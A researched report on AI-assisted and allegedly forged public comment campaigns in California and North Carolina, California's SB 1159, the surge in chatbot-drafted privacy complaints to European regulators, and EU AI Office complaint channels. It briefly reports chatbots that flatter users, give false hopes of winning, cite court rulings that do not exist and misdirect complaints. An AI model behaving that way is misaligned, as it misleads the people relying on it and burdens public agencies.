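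If someone answers the questions, reads the draft and chooses to send it, the e-mail is hers, much as a form letter would be if she signed it. The agency may learn more from it than from a form letter, because it includes her own circumstances. But the same software could write an equally personal e-mail in the name of someone who had never heard of the campaign, and an official could not tell the two apart by reading them.

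### How staff became suspicious

The number of e-mails was the first warning sign, since most items on the board's agenda drew fewer than ten comments. Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, also received an e-mail thanking him for opposing one of the rules his staff had written. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff then reviewed the e-mails' language patterns and metadata, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

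All of this could have an innocent explanation. A platform may use one address to send e-mails for many people, and whoever wrote the template may have thanked the wrong official by mistake. The district's cybersecurity team therefore asked some of the supposed senders whether they had sent the e-mails or authorised someone else to do so.

### Five replies

The team contacted 172 people, and five replied. Two confirmed sending their e-mails, and three said they had no knowledge of theirs. The district said five replies were too few to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

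Three out of five (60%) is a poor basis for estimating how many of the 20,000 e-mails were forged. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty due to chance, would run from about 15% to 95%.

The people who answered the district chose to reply, so they were not a random sample. People whose names were stolen may have been angry enough to answer, or may have taken the district's message for a scam and deleted it. People who did send an e-mail may have seen no reason to confirm it, or may have forgotten it and denied sending it. These tendencies would bias the result in different directions, and nobody knows which was strongest.

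The share of unauthorised messages among the 172 could be anywhere from just under 2% (3 messages), if all 167 people who did not reply had agreed to the e-mails, to 99% (170 messages), if none had. Scaled up to 20,000 e-mails, that is a range from about 350 to 19,800. This estimate assumes that the 172 messages were typical of all the e-mails, which they would not be if staff had picked the ones that looked most suspicious.

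Three people reached in the check said they had not sent the e-mails submitted in their names, and two said they had. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, later reached four people on the list, who all said they had not sent e-mails. If nobody was counted twice, seven people denied sending e-mails and two confirmed it.

Some later accounts made the result of the district's audit sound stronger than it was. A coalition of local governments told state legislators that "many" people had denied knowledge of the e-mails. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, correctly wrote in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* that a majority of respondents had done so, but that majority was three people.

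### AI, consent and the vote

Weinberg (2026) writes in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments flooded the district and that "manufactured" volume drove its decision. Many accounts of the case similarly conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that AI wrote the e-mails, that the senders had not consented, and that the e-mails decided the vote.

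There is little direct evidence that AI wrote the e-mails. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, although the headline of the reprint calls the comments AI-generated. Clevinger has since told the newspaper and Takemura that his company did not use AI tools in this campaign. The district did not reach a definite conclusion.

Clevinger's earlier interview gives some reason to doubt his denial. He boasted that CiviClick had sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters, which sounds like the service its AI provides. But a company can also personalise letters with human writers and mail-merge software, which inserts names and other details into a template.

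The evidence that the campaign used names without consent is better because it comes from the people named. They may have forgotten consenting, or may have agreed to something broader than a particular e-mail, but it would be surprising if all seven were mistaken. The forged net neutrality comments of 2017 showed that this kind of misuse does not require AI.

The claim that the e-mails decided the vote is the hardest to establish. Agency insiders made a weaker claim, telling the Los Angeles Times that the e-mails had "almost certainly" influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", and Clevinger said they had won "by one vote", but both men were promoting their services. The board rejected the rules 7–5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. The rules would have won a majority only if two opponents had switched, or if one had switched and the board's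 thirteenth member had voted in favour.

The board was under a lot of other pressure. Klink listed almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to send letters and testify. In the weeks before the vote, the Trump administration's top federal prosecutor in the region, Bill Essayli, warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of electric heating.

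Supporters of the rules had also sent thousands of comments, according to California Environmental Voters, an advocacy group that backed the rules. The board would therefore have known that opinion was divided, even if it took every e-mail at face value. It also kept the proposal under consideration. It voted to look at more alternatives, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, and sent the proposal back to a committee.

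The e-mails may have changed the outcome anyway, since a wavering member could have seen them as a sign of how voters would react. Board members are elected officials or their appointees, so they have more reason than career staff to care about the number of e-mails. A record of how the seven opponents intended to vote before the e-mails arrived would be better evidence.

### Similar cases in North Carolina and the Bay Area

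CiviClick faced similar accusations in North Carolina that summer. Williams Companies wanted Forsyth County's seven commissioners to support an expansion of the Transco gas pipeline, which it operates. Dan Besse, one of the commissioners, estimated that each of them received between 1,000 and 1,500 nearly identical e-mails in favour. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that two commissioners replied to some of the apparent senders, who said they had not written. The board's chairman told a Williams representative at a public meeting that they "didn't know who Transco was."

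Williams said residents had completed the steps on a web page and sent the messages themselves. But its representative at the meeting said the company had asked outside groups to contact officials, and that the groups' members had opted in "on a holistic basis" to support energy infrastructure. If so, the senders may have agreed to join a list without seeing the e-mail about the pipeline. That could explain how a company can sincerely claim consent from people who say they never wrote.

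Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick was only "a conduit" and did not run campaigns for anyone. That claim is hard to reconcile with his account of the California campaign, in which the company itself found and contacted the senders.

Despite the e-mails, the commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously to ask federal regulators to deny Williams the permit unless the company resolved their safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the e-mails had backfired because such sloppy advocacy made him wonder how carefully Williams would maintain a pipeline.

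In the San Francisco Bay Area, the accusations concern a different platform, Speak4. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group whose members include Chevron, used it to e-mail the board of the local air regulator. The e-mails asked the regulator to study the economic effects of new pollution rules, which the law already required it to do. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the e-mails, and the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not agreed to the ones sent in their names, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026).

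Those ten denials are stronger evidence than the three in Southern California. If the ten people remember correctly, at least 12% of the 85 e-mails were unauthorised, whereas the South Coast check gives a minimum of less than 2% of the messages sampled. The evidence that AI was used is no better than in Southern California, though. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign used none, and the Los Angeles Times corrected Nichols's article, which had stated otherwise.

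### Investigations and California's new law

In February 2026, advocacy groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast e-mails. They also published a search tool, based on the air district's records, that lets people check whether their names appear on any comments. Twenty-two state and local elected officials asked Bonta and four district attorneys in March to investigate both the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*.

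Takemura reports that nobody had opened a formal investigation of the South Coast e-mails by mid-March. Nastri told his board in March that staff were considering a "more aggressive" check of the comments. By early December 2026, no results of such a check, and no charges or official findings about either campaign, appear to have become public.

The legislature moved faster, with state senator Christopher Cabaldon introducing SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation. The Assembly passed it 74–0 in August and the Senate approved the final version 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30. Like most California laws, it should take effect the following January, so it cannot apply to e-mails sent in 2025.

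Under the law, AI systems do not count as persons or members of the public in several statutes on open government, rulemaking and environmental review. It also forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than an ordinary person would. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) contains the full text.

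The ban on false representation would not have settled the South Coast dispute even if it had been in force. It covers only forgery that uses AI, so a company that attached stolen names to a hand-written template would not break it, though it might break other laws. A prosecutor would have had to prove both that CiviClick used AI, which CiviClick denies, and that somebody knew the senders had not agreed. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

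The rest of the law may change little. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) notes, no government agency was treating AI systems as people anyway. The law also lets agencies look for AI with the detection tools that another California statute requires large AI developers to provide. But the committee describes those tools as checking audio, images and video, so they would be useless for e-mails.

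Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because officials might mistake a real person's comment or records request for a machine's. They argued that officials would have to question people about their identity to judge accurately, although California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias. The committee's amendments protected people who use AI for their own comments but did not say how an agency should identify them.

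### Can readers recognise AI-written submissions?

Two experiments from before ChatGPT suggested that officials could not rely on their own judgement to spot machine-written text. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, described the first in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). He used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A program submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website and stopped once they made up more than half of all the comments. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

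He also showed survey respondents a mixture of his comments and real ones. They identified the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance. The respondents were not officials, and someone who reads Medicaid comments for a living might have done better.

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, report sending about 32,000 e-mails to roughly 7,000 American state legislators in 2020. People wrote some of the e-mails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. The legislators' offices answered about 17% of the human-written e-mails and 15% of the AI-written ones.

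The small gap suggests that legislative offices could accept AI-written letters almost as readily as human-written ones. But a reply does not prove that anyone thought the letter genuine, because many offices answer constituents routinely and may barely read their letters. Each legislator also received only four or five e-mails, so the experiment did not test how offices respond to a flood.

Newer research has produced more mixed results. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), asked people to judge whether AI had generated each of 300 articles. Those who rarely used LLMs did little better than chance. But when five frequent users voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300. An agency could therefore probably improve its detection by choosing readers who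 often use LLMs, although e-mails are much shorter than articles and contain less evidence. Text from newer models may also be harder to recognise.

In the experiments by Shin and colleagues, editing with ChatGPT made consumer complaints more persuasive, so AI-written text may also have lost the slight disadvantage it had in 2020.

Even with perfect detection, the South Coast staff would not have known whether the people named as senders had agreed to the e-mails. The North Carolina commissioners learned that something was wrong by writing back to the people named as senders in their case.

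## European privacy regulators and AI-drafted complaints, 2025–2026

Many European privacy regulators received a record number of complaints in 2025 and suspect that chatbots are partly responsible, according to *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* (Coin-Deleau, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024. Complaints rose 62% in Hamburg and 70% in Lower Saxony. The authorities do not describe complaints filed under stolen names or an organiser behind the increase. Most people seem to have complained on their own account, some after a chatbot told them where to write and drafted the letter.

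European privacy regulators enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They already oversee AI companies because the GDPR applies to companies that use personal data to train or run AI models. In 2025, Berlin's authority (BlnBDI) tried to have the Chinese AI app DeepSeek blocked, according to its *Jahresbericht 2025*, and Hamburg's considered emergency proceedings against Meta. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law within EU institutions, is also becoming the market surveillance authority for the AI systems those institutions use, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

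### Record numbers

The authorities count different things. Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* calls the 16,160 Irish cases complaints, while Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* describes the same 45% rise as a rise in "contacts", which may include simple questions. Berlin's authority received 9,224 submissions, of which 2,856 were formal complaints and 6,368 were requests for advice. Three other German states publish figures for complaints alone: Hamburg in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), Lower Saxony in LfD Niedersachsen's *Datenschutzbeschwerden erreichen 2025 Rekordniveau* (2026), and Schleswig-Holstein in a statement by its authority, ULD (2026).

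| Place | What the authority counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | New cases | about 11,100 | 16,160 | 45% |
| Berlin | Complaints and requests for advice | about 6,100 | 9,224 | about 50% |
| Hamburg | Complaints | 2,607 | 4,220 | 62% |
| Lower Saxony | Complaints | 2,361 | 4,022 | 70% |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Complaints | 1,628 | 2,276 | 40% |

The numbers kept rising in 2026. In May an official of the Irish commission said contacts in the first months of the year were 60% above their 2024 level. That rate would produce about 17,800 cases over the full year, though the commission has also said it is heading for more than 20,000.

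### Complaints to the wrong authority

The EDPS can act only against EU institutions. In 2025 it received 2,725 complaints about private companies, national authorities and others outside its mandate, up from 555 in 2024. The number rose almost fivefold, or by 391%, although the EDPS described the increase as "almost 500%" in its annual report. It also received 133 admissible complaints, 23% more than in 2024. Complaints outside its mandate made up 95% of the total in 2025, up from 84%.

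The EDPS links the increase to automated and AI-based tools that misdirect people. This is plausible, since a chatbot asked about privacy complaints in Europe could easily suggest a body called the European Data Protection Supervisor. The slower growth in admissible complaints is also consistent with this explanation, because most of them come from people who work for EU institutions and are less likely to need a chatbot to find the right office.

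Misdirected complaints explain much less of the growth in Schleswig-Holstein, where 437 complaints (19%) belonged with other authorities in 2025, compared with 301 (18%) in 2024. If chatbots were behind the increase, they usually directed people to the correct authority.

A complaint within an authority's remit may still be unfounded. Lower Saxony's regulator, the LfD Niedersachsen, stresses in *Zusätzliche Informationen zum Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) that its total counts complaints received, not violations found. The same is true of the other totals in the table, so they are a better measure of workload than of misconduct.

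### How much of the increase comes from AI

Some complaints contain direct evidence of chatbot use. Lower Saxony's authority found leftovers of chatbot conversations in complaints. Irish complainants have pasted in a chatbot's entire answer, along with their own question or the chatbot's offer of further help. Berlin's authority has received complaints that cite court rulings and legal literature that do not exist, according to BlnBDI's *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen* (2026).

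None of these authorities gives a figure for AI-drafted complaints. Counting the obvious cases would miss complaints that people edited before sending. Even a complete count would not show how many people complained only because they had AI to help, since some would have complained without it.

Officials also differ in how much of the rise they attribute to AI. The Irish official, Paul McDonagh-Forde, attributed the rise across Europe largely to LLMs. Berlin's annual report calls AI one considerable cause among many. In January 2026 Lower Saxony's authority named chatbots as one of two main causes, but by August it said only that AI had "possibly" contributed, alongside greater awareness of privacy rights and the spread of private surveillance cameras. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, thinks AI and the general move to digital services explain the upward trend but not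 the leap in 2025.

The timing gives some support to Lower Saxony's original explanation. Complaints there rose slowly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, from 2,058 that year to 2,361 in 2024, and then jumped to 4,022. The availability of chatbots alone cannot account for a jump more than two years after the release. But the authority pointed specifically to chatbots built into search engines, which reach people who were only looking for information and often mention the option of complaining and supply a draft.

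Complaints in Lower Saxony also increased in nearly every subject area, which suggests a general cause such as easier filing. Organisations reported only 5% more data breaches there and 16% fewer in Ireland. Breach reports are an imperfect comparison because they cover leaks and hacking but not intrusive cameras or ignored requests. Still, they give no sign that organisations suddenly became much worse at protecting data.

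Fuchs puts more weight on poor customer service. He writes that companies make simple tasks such as deleting an account very complicated, and that their support chatbots keep redirecting users without resolving their problems. Someone who cannot find out what data a company holds, or get it corrected, then has a privacy complaint as well as a consumer one. On this account, AI contributes both through the support chatbots that cause grievances and through the chatbots that help people write complaints.

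AI probably explains most of the misdirected complaints to the EDPS and a substantial part of the increase in Lower Saxony. The case is weaker for Hamburg, where specific grievances clearly contributed.

Chatbots also affect how much work each complaint takes. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's commissioners, said staff have to "hone in on what's being complained about" and asked the public for "something short and to the point". Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, says chatbots' predictions often give people false hopes of winning. Fuchs has noticed that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. Complainants may be slower to accept a rejection if a chatbot has assured them they will win.

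### Complaints about Meta's AI training

In Hamburg, AI was also the subject of many complaints. MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog sees record GDPR complaints in 2025* (2026) reports that complaints rose most sharply for social media and dating platforms, mainly because of complaints about Meta. Complaints about social networks nearly tripled. People objected to Meta's use of their data to train AI models and to its "pay or consent" model, in which users must either pay for a subscription or agree to the use of their data for advertising.

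AI training was a main cause of the increase in complaints about online platforms, but not necessarily of the whole 62% rise, and MLex gives no separate number for it. Lower Saxony recorded only 20 complaints against AI operators in 2025, the first year it had any. Meta's German office is in Hamburg, which may help explain the difference.

The complaints did not stop Meta's AI training. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order against initiating* reports that on May 27, 2025, Hamburg's authority decided, in agreement with the other German regulators, not to start emergency proceedings against Meta. Four days earlier, a higher court in Cologne had refused a consumer group's request to halt the training, and the authority took that ruling into account. Because the authority had a legal reason to hold back, its decision is poor evidence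 that the flood of complaints weakened enforcement.

### The duty to handle complaints

EU law gives privacy regulators much less freedom to ignore complaints than American agencies usually have. Richard de la Tour (2024) sets out the rules in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehorde (Demandes excessives)*, which he wrote as an advocate general, an adviser who proposes a ruling to the EU's Court of Justice.

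Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone who believes an organisation is using their data unlawfully may complain to a data protection authority, for instance in the country where they live or work. Article 57 requires the authority to make complaining easy, for example with an online form, and to handle complaints free of charge. It must investigate each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and inform the complainant of the progress and outcome within a reasonable time. Staff can therefore spend less effort on a minor complaint than on a serious one, but they must handle both diligently.

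Article 78 lets complainants sue the authority to challenge its decision, or if it has not handled the complaint or has told them nothing for three months. In one successful case, an administrative court in Wiesbaden held that a data protection authority must take action against Schufa, Germany's best-known credit bureau, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker January 2026* (2026). Complainants may also sue the organisation that used the data, without waiting for the authority. The right to complain under the EU AI Act is much weaker, since authorities only have to take complaints into account.

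The main exception, Article 57(4), lets an authority refuse to act or charge a reasonable fee to cover its costs if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive, in particular because of their repetitive character". The authority must prove that the exception applies.

### Seventy-seven complaints in Austria

Austria's data protection authority relied on this exception in April 2020 to refuse a complaint from a man identified in court documents as FR. He had complained that an organisation failed to answer his request for access to his data within the one-month deadline. The authority called the complaint excessive because he had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months, all about organisations that had not responded in time to his requests to see or delete his data. He also telephoned the authority regularly to add facts and discuss further complaints.

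FR sued, and in December 2022 an Austrian court annulled the refusal. The court held that an authority could call complaints excessive only if they were vexatious or abusive as well as frequent. The authority appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice, in Case C-416/23, whether Article 57(4) covered complaints at all, whether a large number was enough to make them excessive, and whether an authority could freely choose between charging a fee and refusing to act.

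FR argued that the exception covered only requests for information about privacy rights, which Article 57 lists as a separate task. Richard de la Tour disagreed, reasoning that a complaint is a kind of request in everyday language. He also reasoned that the rule requiring authorities to work free of charge applies to all their tasks, so the exception to that rule should too.

He also argued that a power to refuse some complaints can improve the protection of privacy overall. Handling abusive complaints in the normal way uses up an authority's resources "for no legitimate reason", so other people wait longer and staff may handle their complaints less well.

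The Court agreed in January 2025 that the exception covers complaints, but made it hard to use. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) quotes the Court's conclusion that requests are not excessive "solely on account of their number during a specific period". An authority must show from the circumstances of the case that the person had an abusive intention. It could do so by showing that the complaints were not objectively necessary to protect the person's rights and served some unrelated purpose. A large number of complaints may point to abuse, but a fixed limit could undermine the rights the GDPR guarantees. If an authority proves abuse, it may either charge a fee or refuse to act, as long as it gives reasons and the choice is proportionate.

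The ruling protects people who report many real violations. If 77 organisations each ignore a person's request, each has missed a legal deadline, and that person has good reason to complain 77 times. Under the US Department of Education's 2018 rule on mass filers, staff had to dismiss such a series of complaints even if every one was valid.

A later case, *Brillen Rottler*, suggests what abuse might look like. It concerned a similar exception that lets companies refuse excessive requests from people to see their data. According to the Law Society of Ireland, the Court held that even a single request can be excessive if the person is only trying to engineer an advantage. One sign could be a pattern of requests to many companies, each followed by a claim for compensation. An authority could look for such a pattern among people who file many complaints with it, whether or not they use AI.

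Article 57(4) offers little help against the kind of increase that authorities saw in 2025. If 4,000 people each send one complaint, there is no repetition and probably no abusive intention. An authority can still refuse complaints that are manifestly unfounded, but it has to read them first. A complaint that cites an invented court ruling is not necessarily unfounded, because the complainant may have a real grievance that a chatbot argued badly.

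### Were the authorities already inactive?

The privacy campaign group noyb, which files many complaints itself, rejects the idea that complainants are the problem. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) accuses the Austrian authority of setting an arbitrary limit of two complaints a month per person. FR, the complainant in the CJEU case, averaged almost four. Max Schrems, the group's founder, argues that people would file fewer complaints if the authority consistently punished violations.

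The group's figures predate the 2025 surge. In 2023, the Austrian authority conducted 4,030 proceedings, including 765 investigations it opened on its own initiative. It imposed 55 fines, or one for every 73 proceedings. Authorities across the EU issued fines at a similar rate in 2022, with 1,819 fines from 140,106 proceedings.

A low rate of fines does not by itself prove inactivity, because some complaints are unfounded and others end when the company supplies the missing data. Authorities can also issue reprimands and orders, but Hamburg's authority rarely did so either. In 2025 it received 4,220 complaints and issued 22 reprimands, two orders and 19 fines totaling about €777,000.

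noyb has better evidence on delays. Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide a case, yet noyb says that even a simple complaint about an unlawful cookie banner can take three years. AI-drafted complaints cannot have caused delays that began before they were common. The authority's staff had also grown from 43 to 60 since 2020, although noyb accepts that it needs a larger budget.

FR filed 77 complaints in 20 months, or about 46 a year, which is roughly 2% of the 2,389 domestic complaints the authority received in 2023. His phone calls may have made each one take more time than usual, but he can hardly have been the main burden on the office.

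noyb's own account also shows that delay is only part of its disagreement with the authority. The group objects that officials close many cases once a company finally complies, sometimes after years of dispute. The complainant then gets the data, and the office saves time. But a company that knows it can end a case this way has little reason to answer the next request promptly, and the next person has to complain as well.

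Complaints that look repetitive can lead to stronger enforcement if an authority connects them. Fuchs writes that individual cases may be unexciting but together often reveal systematic problems. His office recently imposed a six-figure fine on a company that had repeatedly mishandled customers' requests to see their data.

### New rules for cross-border cases

From April 2027, an EU regulation adopted in November 2025 will change how authorities handle complaints that involve more than one country. At present, national authorities can demand different information before they accept a complaint. The regulation sets one list of required information for all of them, so a complaint that is admissible in Vienna will also be admissible in Dublin.

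It also creates an early resolution procedure. If a company has corrected the violation and the complainant does not object, the authorities can close the case before beginning the full cross-border procedure. This resembles the Austrian practice that noyb criticises, except that the complainant can prevent the closure. Other cases will normally have a deadline of 12 or 15 months, depending on the procedure, with extensions for the most complex.

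Common requirements could help officials reject incomplete complaints sooner, but an LLM can fill in a standard list as easily as it can write a letter. Early resolution may save more work, especially when someone only wants an account deleted. The effect on the 2025 surge would still have been small in some places, such as Hamburg, where the authority handled 96 new European cases that year, compared with more than 4,000 complaints overall.

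The European Commission has separately proposed changes to the GDPR, including a right for companies to refuse abusive requests from people who want to see their data. All of FR's complaints began with requests that organisations had not answered. If companies could refuse requests more easily, authorities might receive fewer valid complaints about unanswered requests but would have to settle more disputes about whether a request was abusive.

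### Ombudsmen in Brussels and Australia

The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, has had a similar increase in complaints. The office handled 3,490 in 2025, up 54% from 2024. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* puts the 2024 figure at 2,264. The Ombudsman's office has about 75 staff, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Some of its current inquiries concern AI regulation, including how the European Commission oversees the drafting of technical standards for AI.

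The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* classifies 2,249 of the complaints, or 64%, as outside the office's mandate. It attributes the increase partly to AI tools, through which people learn about the Ombudsman but often get inaccurate advice. Some people first complain to an EU institution that has nothing to do with their problem, do not believe its explanation, and then complain to the Ombudsman about its refusal to act. Campaigns about the Middle East, European defence and Romania's annulled presidential election also produced mass complaints outside the mandate.

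In October 2025 the office stopped registering complaints sent by e-mail. Senders now receive a standard reply that explains the office's mandate and directs them to an online form. From January through October, about 67% of complaints were outside the mandate. In November and December the share fell to 47%.

Part of this fall comes from a change in counting, since an e-mail now counts only if the sender then completes the form. But the form does not seem to have deterred many people with complaints the office could consider. The published shares imply that registered complaints outside the mandate fell from about 200 a month to about 100, while those within it held steady or rose slightly. Two months is a short period to judge by, and overall demand may also have changed. The office has also hired an AI officer and set up an AI taskforce, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for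 stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026).

Australia's financial ombudsman, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has more trouble with the content of AI-drafted complaints than with complaints sent to the wrong body. It received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. A spokesperson said that AI-generated complaints sometimes include irrelevant or inaccurate material, or legal arguments that do not apply in Australia. Staff then have to search through a lot of text to find the actual dispute, which can delay its resolution. A better complaint form would help less here, because these complaints already reach the right body.

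### What work suffered

Berlin's privacy authority admits to delays most clearly, saying that longer handling times are hardly avoidable, though it does not say how much longer. A separate desk screens all submissions, answers many of them with standard information and passes complaints to specialists only once they are complete. The authority says this system keeps first replies reasonably quick.

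The EDPS replied to all 2,725 complaints outside its mandate, or about 11 every working day. It concluded 79 admissible complaints, two more than in 2024, and had 180 open at the end of the year. New admissible complaints exceeded concluded ones by 15 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. The backlog was therefore growing before the surge, but replying to thousands of misdirected complaints may have kept staff from closing more cases.

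The Irish commission's output rose in 2025 despite the flood. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 43% more than in 2024, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. It also finished 275 investigations into electronic marketing, up 88%, and four large inquiries, one of which ended in a €530 million fine for TikTok. Many of these cases must have been well advanced before 2025, so any effect of the flood on large investigations may appear only later. About a quarter of the commission's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, and they averaged roughly 220 new cases each in 2025.

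The European Ombudsman reports significant strain on its resources but opened 19% more inquiries than the year before. None of these bodies names an investigation it dropped because of the additional complaints. Their statistics would not include inquiries that officials never had time to open.

In Austria, budget cuts coincided with a marked increase in complaints. The Datenschutzbehörde's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026) says that initial screening gave staff some relief and that the authority still managed most of its work. But its head, Matthias Schmidl, warns that it cannot take on its new tasks, including duties under the AI Act, without more money and staff.

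## Complaint channels at the EU AI Office, 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It has three channels for reporting suspected violations: a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies whose products run on another developer's model, and an anonymous tool for whistleblowers. The public tool does not accept complaints that a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models, such as the duty to evaluate the most advanced ones for serious risks. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published any counts of the complaints received.

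The whistleblower tool opened first, in late November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The Commission published the channel for companies on July 31, 2026, two days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

### Who may use each channel

In the AI Act, a "downstream provider" is a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model. The terms below come from the European Commission's guide to the complaint tool, its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) and its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

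| | Public tool (Article 85) | Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any person or organisation | Companies with an AI product built on another developer's model | People with a professional connection to a developer |
| About whom | Companies behind AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises | Developers of general-purpose models | Both groups |
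| What to send | The country and a detailed description | A signed form with reasons, proof of eligibility and enough facts to assess the claim | A report, with documents if available |
| Name required | Yes | Yes | No |
| What follows | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit | The same, plus a chance to comment before the Commission closes a case that began with the complaint | Updates and questions through a secure inbox |

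Under Article 85, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, a complainant using the public tool needs only "grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act. Complainants do not have to show personal harm, so a campaign group or a competitor can file as easily as a user.

The whistleblower tool is for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, among others. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), states that reports may also concern deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, if the AI Office supervises them directly. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. For the tool's first eight months, insiders had to rely on its encryption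 and their own anonymity.

Anonymity makes it hard to keep outsiders from using the tool, because a sender cannot prove where she works without revealing who she is. Staff can still use the inbox to ask about details that only an insider would know.

### What the public tool covers

The public tool covers only AI systems under the AI Office's "exclusive competence", which it supervises instead of national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines two kinds of such systems. The first kind is built on a general-purpose model made by the system's own developer or another company in the same corporate group. The second is part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in another EU law. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, lists Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these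 platforms and search engines.

National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including those used in critical infrastructure, in courts, and by police, border agencies and financial institutions. They also supervise most deployers. If an employer misuses a chatbot, a complaint about the employer goes to a national authority even when the AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer.

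The tool also excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. These developers must document their models, give certain information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A novelist who thinks a developer has no proper copyright policy therefore cannot use the public tool, although a publisher with its own AI product might be able to use the downstream channel.

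### Two sample complaints

Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, as B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) explains. If a chatbot claims to be a human adviser, a user in Copenhagen can complain to the AI Office, provided the company behind the chatbot also developed its model.

The AI Office may then demand information from the company or inspect its premises, even before opening a formal investigation. A formal case can end with binding promises from the company, a finding that it broke the rules, or a decision to close the case. For most violations, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to PPC Land. The AI Office must publish the decision, but it does not have to open a case. It promises to send the woman only a reference number and, if her complaint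 falls outside its remit, a notice saying so.

If an airline had built the chatbot on a model it licensed from a developer, the Danish authorities would be responsible for the complaint, and the AI Office could forward it to them with her consent. But in August Denmark had not decided who would supervise these rules, because a bill to settle the question had lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the news agency Ritzau that a citizen who spots an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

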